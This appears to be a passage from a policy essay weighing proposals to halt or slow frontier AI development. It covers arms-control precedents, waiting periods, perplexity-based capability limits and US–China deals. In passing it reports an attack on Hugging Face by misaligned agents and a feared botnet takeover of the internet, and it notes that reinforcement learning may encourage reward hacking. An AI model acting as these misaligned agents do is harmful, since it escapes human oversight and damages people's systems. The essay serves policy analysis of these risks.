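The early stages could attract people who oppose a halt. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two powers can still make the race safer, and that the United States can benefit without trusting China or slowing its own development. The Carnegie Endowment thinks both countries would gain by sharing safety tests. Many who joined for these reasons would leave when the talks turned to limits on training, so agreement on transparency is only weak evidence that a halt would follow. But transparency is worth having even without a halt.

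Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that such a pact does not require trust, as long as each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Agreeing on the warning signs in advance would help with political will, because leaders would not have to start negotiating in the middle of a crisis. It would still be hard to recognise when AI has reached a threshold, a difficulty Anthropic has already had with its own thresholds.

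Some researchers think politics is already the main constraint. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who questioned employees and examined hardware by hand could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for data centres that inspectors know about, but much less so for undeclared chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of safety commitments the two countries can make. If so, political will is weak partly because verification is weak, and better inspection tools might make leaders more willing to negotiate.

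### What arms control adds, and where the comparison fails

Advocates of a halt often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Under START I, a 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, each side shared data from its missile test flights. Scher and colleagues consider this data sharing a particularly relevant precedent for checking what happens inside a data centre.

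| Agreement | What members gave up | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspections, with permanent monitors at one factory in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
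| START I, 1991 | Part of their long-range nuclear forces | Inspections and shared flight data | Both sides met the limits; the treaty expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Routine inspections, plus a right to demand one anywhere | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| New START, 2010 | Part of their long-range nuclear forces | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty reached its end date in 2026 |

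This record shows that rivals let each other's inspectors in for decades, contrary to the claim that they never would. Inspections also seem to have mattered, since the agreement without them is the one that a superpower broke on the largest scale. MIRI's limit of 20 surprise inspections a year in any country is close to the number Washington and Moscow accepted under New START.

The START treaties are weaker evidence that two rival countries would agree to a complete halt. They let each side keep enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither had to trust the inspectors with its survival. A halt would require both countries to give up a technology that each may think would decide the contest between them. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are closer precedents because they prohibit the weapons entirely, but neither weapon was as useful to a nuclear power as its leaders expect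 AI to be.

AI chips are also harder to inspect than long-range missiles. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, so inspectors mostly have to count them, whereas AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors have to find out what they are computing. Civilian nuclear power is a better comparison, because international inspectors already track uranium through working commercial plants. Even that system depends on governments cooperating. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of North Korean sites connected with undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

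Time may be the biggest difference from nuclear arms control. The INF Treaty came 42 years after the first atomic bombs, and the START I negotiations alone took nine years. Diplomats would have to work much faster on AI if its developers are even roughly right about how soon superintelligence could arrive. They could borrow much of the text from existing treaties, as MIRI's draft does from the chemical weapons treaty. But the two governments would also need to agree that the danger is real, whereas governments needed no persuading about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

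Scher and colleagues also list cases in which states used force or sabotage against weapons programmes: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In each case, the attackers were far stronger than the target. These precedents make it believable that a US–Chinese coalition would stop a smaller country, but they don't show how the United States or China would stop the other.

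### Benefits delayed

Even if governments could agree to a halt, opponents would say it would do too much harm, starting with the deaths of people waiting for medical advances that AI might have brought. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a forum comment, accepts that these deaths would be a real loss, but argues that a five-year pause could still be right even if the chance of AI ruin were only 5%.

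A rough calculation shows when that holds. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die in five years, or just under 4% of the people now alive. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by four percentage points would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. If the risk of extinction were 5%, the pause would have to remove most of it. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

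A longer halt has to reduce extinction risk by more to be worthwhile. Under the same extreme assumption, a 20-year halt would need to reduce it by about 15 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% could therefore support a short pause but reasonably reject MIRI's, which might last decades. A smaller reduction could be enough for two reasons. The draft agreement allows AI built for drug discovery and diagnosis, so medical progress would slow rather than stop. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone not yet born, which matters a great deal to people who count future generations.

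Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than discover too late that a short one had failed.

### A pause that never ends

Another worry is that a halt would become permanent by accident. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026) argues against pausing and attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, and if a pause broke that momentum, markets would panic and the money would be hard to bring back. For this reason, wolajacy thinks a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks now may be the best chance to build it.

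Grace disagrees almost completely. She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last an extremely long time, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little.

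Both the chance of a permanent halt and the value of a world under one affect the answer. Let a good future with superintelligence be worth 1, extinction 0 and a permanent halt v. Extinction has probability r if development continues and h if it resumes after a pause. If the pause has a probability p of never ending, it is still the better choice when:

p < (r − h) / (1 − h − v)

For example, if r = 20%, h = 10% and a world that never builds superintelligence is worth nothing, pausing is better only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 11%. If that world is worth half as much as the good future, the limit rises to 25%. If it is worth 0.8, pausing is better however likely the halt is to be permanent, because a permanent halt is then as good as not pausing. wolajacy combines a low v with a high p, whereas Grace needs only a low p.

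The historical evidence on whether governments would agree to a lasting halt is mixed. Many countries banned reproductive human cloning decades ago and have shown no sign of lifting the bans. But cloning never had AI's potential for profit or military power, and AI recovered from funding slumps in the 1970s and late 1980s.

wolajacy's own argument also implies a slow restart rather than none, because chips would keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years and budgets stayed flat, the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured in one year would take about four and a half. That would be a serious delay for anyone who wants superintelligence soon, but it would not be permanent. Many advocates of a halt would welcome it.

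The greater danger of getting stuck in a halt may come from the treaty's rules. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to change the treaty, so either could block an end to the restrictions even after researchers had solved alignment. The other could leave, but only after giving up its chips and advanced chip-making equipment. The draft does provide for a review conference every three years, and negotiators could reduce the risk further by making the restrictions lapse unless both countries renewed them. However, that would also make it easier for one country to end a halt too early.

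### Surveillance, power and the American lead

MIRI's plan would concentrate AI hardware in monitored sites and keep track of researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that narrow legal powers, shared international control and openness would make abuse harder.

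The comparison with ten people in control assumes that alignment works, which MIRI considers unlikely on the present course. The argument about dictatorship adds little for people who share that pessimism, because they see extinction as the main danger of carrying on. It matters more to people who are more hopeful about alignment, but they also have less reason to want a halt. The new government powers, by contrast, would exist from the day the treaty began. Pointing to existing surveillance does little to reassure people who fear government power, since they usually object to that too.

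Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of a halt. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei argues against a pause, warning that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a strong reason to reject a long unilateral pause, but a joint halt would stop China too. The United States would give up the chance to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, but it would also avoid the risk of losing that race or building a system it could not control.

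In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten China with throttling, then give that up in return for a mutual agreement on pace. A halt that froze both countries where they stood would preserve the American advantage, which might please Congress and offend Beijing, while letting China catch up first would do the reverse. Each side has less to concede if the gap is small when talks begin, so China's recent progress may make a deal somewhat easier to reach, though it also makes cheating more dangerous.

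## Whether waiting periods and capability limits fill the gap

An agreement on pace, like the one Salib proposes, requires less of governments than a halt. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each suggested ways to slow AI without stopping it, and the AI Futures Project had already published a plan for the United States and China to slow down together. Governments are more likely to adopt measures like these than MIRI's treaty. But an enforceable fallback has to work on a developer that wants to continue, and most of these measures would not.

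### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

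Amodei's essay proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would halt development, and Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

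Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Much of the disagreement over the company proposals is about how long this research will take, because American companies could gain perhaps a year without China's cooperation, but not many years.

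In November, Amodei gave three reasons for still opposing a general pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. The first is not a reason to oppose a joint halt, and the second applies to any delay, including the ones Amodei supports.

Critics dispute the third claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes it as a belief that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate for where AI is going.

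### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. One of its five principles is a waiting period to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, such as by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI", in which each model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. During the waiting period, which might initially last 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

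A stronger model would trigger the waiting period, so officials would not first have to show that the model was dangerous. They would still have to decide what counts as a significant increase in capability, and a company might try to stay below that threshold by improving its models in small steps. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The waiting period does not limit the use of chips, so a company could keep its data centres running at full power while its staff and older models worked on the next system. Under Anthropic's trial, the new model can also do safety and security work from the first day. This exemption is sensible because it gives alignment researchers the best tools first. But some work, such as finding errors in training code, makes models both safer and more capable, so an inspector would sometimes struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research.

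The time gained depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research k times as fast as the old model does. In a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W/k days with the new model, so the wait delays progress by:

W(1 − 1/k)

| Speed-up from the new model (k) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
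| 1.2 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period has little effect while each model is only a slightly better researcher than the last, and more effect as self-improvement speeds up. It also limits how often one generation can help build the next. However fast training became, this could happen at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, and 26 times with a 14-day wait.

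A long waiting period is a reasonable guard against the fastest kind of self-improvement. It protects much less against a dangerous model that a company builds at the ordinary pace, because the company may continue when the wait ends unless another rule prevents it.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version of the waiting period. The Straits Times treats the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculating that if six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days.

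By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. These totals assume no progress during the waits, which Häggström acknowledges is optimistic. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the added time would be halved, to six weeks from Anthropic's version and six to nine months from the legal one.

Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. He compares Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

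Anthropic's other recent steps may matter more than the 14-day wait. Amodei announced that more than 100 additional technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company will also extend its delay to pretraining beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. These decisions slow capabilities research and speed up safety research, but Anthropic is free to reverse them, and Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

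### The power to block a training run

Another part of Amodei's framework comes much closer to an enforceable fallback. In *AI*, a two-part commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a training run inside a company as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

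This law would let American officials act on risk alone, which they now have no authority to do. Evaluators inside the company could report the company if it ignored an order.

The agency would need a rule for deciding what to block. According to Parekh, Amodei suggested two in September. One would limit the compute that companies may use for capabilities research, and the other would block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer, whereas the first only slows them down.

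Parekh adds that a cap on compute would reduce demand for chips directly, while a capability threshold would not. The preference also moves Amodei further from the critics, who want to control chips because outsiders can count them. Capability is much harder to measure. Anthropic found its own thresholds ambiguous even with full access to its models. A government agency would be more independent but would not have better tests. A lot would therefore depend on how the law treated unclear results. They would stop the run if the company had to show that its next model was safe, but not if the agency had to show that the model was dangerous.

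Amodei's plan restricts chips only to keep them from rivals. It supports tighter export controls on China, and Mowshowitz lists the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ones Amodei wants Congress to pass. None of these bills provides a way to stop an American developer. They could still help prepare for a halt, since the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips, and tracking chips is the first of Barnett's preparatory steps.

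In September, before Amodei outlined the law, Karpf (2026) criticized the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf argues that supervisors influence banks only because serious government penalties back them, and also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The law outlined in November would address the point about penalties, but for now METR's evaluators can examine Anthropic's work and report what they find, but cannot stop a training run.

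David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion has some basis, since the head of a leading company wrote the outline, and the expense of testing and auditing could discourage a newcomer that was catching up. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as the first part of Parekh's commentary notes, so they would bind Anthropic before they bound any start-up. Karpf also distrusts companies that write their own rules, but wants the government to have more power over them.

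The plan's chances in Washington are uncertain. Parekh reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI law for 2027. President Trump would still have to sign it, and Parekh says Washington called Amodei's September proposal a hoax.

State governments could act sooner. Amodei intends the five principles to apply to state and foreign laws too, and wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a law there could cover three of the leading developers, though it would do nothing about developers in China.

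### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. They want "evolving limits" on this gap, and would have developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

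They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining and before any later training, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 at the point where its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

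Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can watch the loss fall during training and stop the run when it reaches the limit, without waiting weeks for tests of the finished model. A perplexity limit also still applies when a new pretraining method produces a stronger model from the same compute, because the model's perplexity falls. A limit on FLOPs misses such improvements, so MIRI's compute limit would have to come down every year to have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, for roughly this reason.

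Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the OpenAI proposal four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that basing a limit on loss would have drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan also notes that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable.

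A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". That seems right, because training that rewards high scores can encourage reward hacking.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would stretch a year of progress to about two years, with a range of 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially once a limit had made later training the main way to improve models. The slowdown would then probably be smaller. Even so, halving the speed of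 progress would provide far more time than a 14-day wait.

The proposal has larger gaps than the choice of measure, because Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit should be or assign an outside body to check or enforce it. Under the scheme Pachocki described a week earlier, each developer would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company could therefore measure its own model and decide for itself whether its monitoring was good enough to continue.

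In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This criticism fits the proposal's current text, though perhaps not its authors' intentions. The Rupture Brief quotes their statement that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Pachocki has since said that "we must establish a stopping point".

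Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret set of texts, which would make the scores comparable and harder to game. Kaplan's reply already calls for evaluators inside the companies. The developers would still have to agree on a numerical limit, find a second measure for what models learn after pretraining, and give somebody the power to stop a company that exceeded the limit. Amodei's law could provide that power, and it could use OpenAI's measure for its capability thresholds, which need one.

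### A negotiated slowdown

The company proposals leave out China or postpone the question. Amodei's third step is global coordination, but Lifland complains that the November essay hardly mentions it and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries manage an accident, but it would not limit what either may train.

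The AI Futures Project would start by seeking a deal with China. Lifland names two that the United States could try to negotiate after pausing its own research. Plan A is the slowdown that the project set out in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Plan S is the full halt in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI. If the talks failed, Lifland would fall back on Plan B, which includes looking for ways to slow China down.

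Both deals would need the two governments to limit AI development and check on each other. Plan S keeps its restrictions until experts agree that they can align superintelligence, but Plan A's projected timeline has superintelligence arriving in 2040, so it must eventually permit progress that Plan S forbids.

Plan A should be easier to sign than Plan S, because companies and investors could look forward to better models and neither country would have to give up superintelligence indefinitely. But Plan A could also be harder to verify. Any large new training run violates Plan S, whereas inspectors of a slowdown have to establish that development is going no faster than the two governments agreed.

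Algorithmic progress is a serious problem for any slowdown that relies mainly on compute. Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. Compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, and efficiency improves by the factor g. If governments froze compute at its present level, only the second kind of growth would continue, and progress would run at this share of its normal speed:

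ln g / (ln g + ln 5)

If compute were frozen and g were 3, progress would continue at about 41% of its normal speed. Superintelligence that was four years away, roughly as in the project's scenario, would then take about ten years and arrive around 2036. If g were 10, it would arrive around 2033. Delaying it until 2040 would require slowing progress to about 29% of its normal speed, which a compute freeze would do only if g were below about 1.9. Most published estimates of g are higher than that.

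A slowdown could therefore miss its target date by years unless governments also restricted research or cut compute below its present level. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a freeze might also reduce g, in which case governments might need to do less. But g could rise instead if AI systems take over more of the research.

Plan A can tolerate some algorithmic progress because it aims to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Governments could measure how capable new models were and tighten the limits on compute whenever progress was faster than planned. That would work only with a reliable measure of capability, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet agreed on. Plan S addresses algorithmic progress more directly by restricting research, but the resulting surveillance and lost science make the plan very hard to accept.

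### How the mechanisms compare

The table puts the four questions to each proposal, with Plan S included for comparison.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | None from outside | Anthropic's use of that model in capabilities research |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | A frontier model has significantly greater capabilities | Lawmakers; an agency could lengthen the wait | Law and embedded evaluators; no action on chips | Frontier companies under the law |
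| Amodei's power to block training | Capabilities outrun safety and security | A government agency | A legal order to the company | Frontier companies under the law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Perplexity reaches a level that nobody has set | Each developer | None | Developers that agree to take part |
| Plan A | The United States and China agree to slow down | The two governments | Checks by each country on the other | Developers in both countries |
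| Plan S | The treaty enters into force | The United States and China jointly | Inspectors, control of chips and, as a last resort, force | Training, post-training and research in all member countries |
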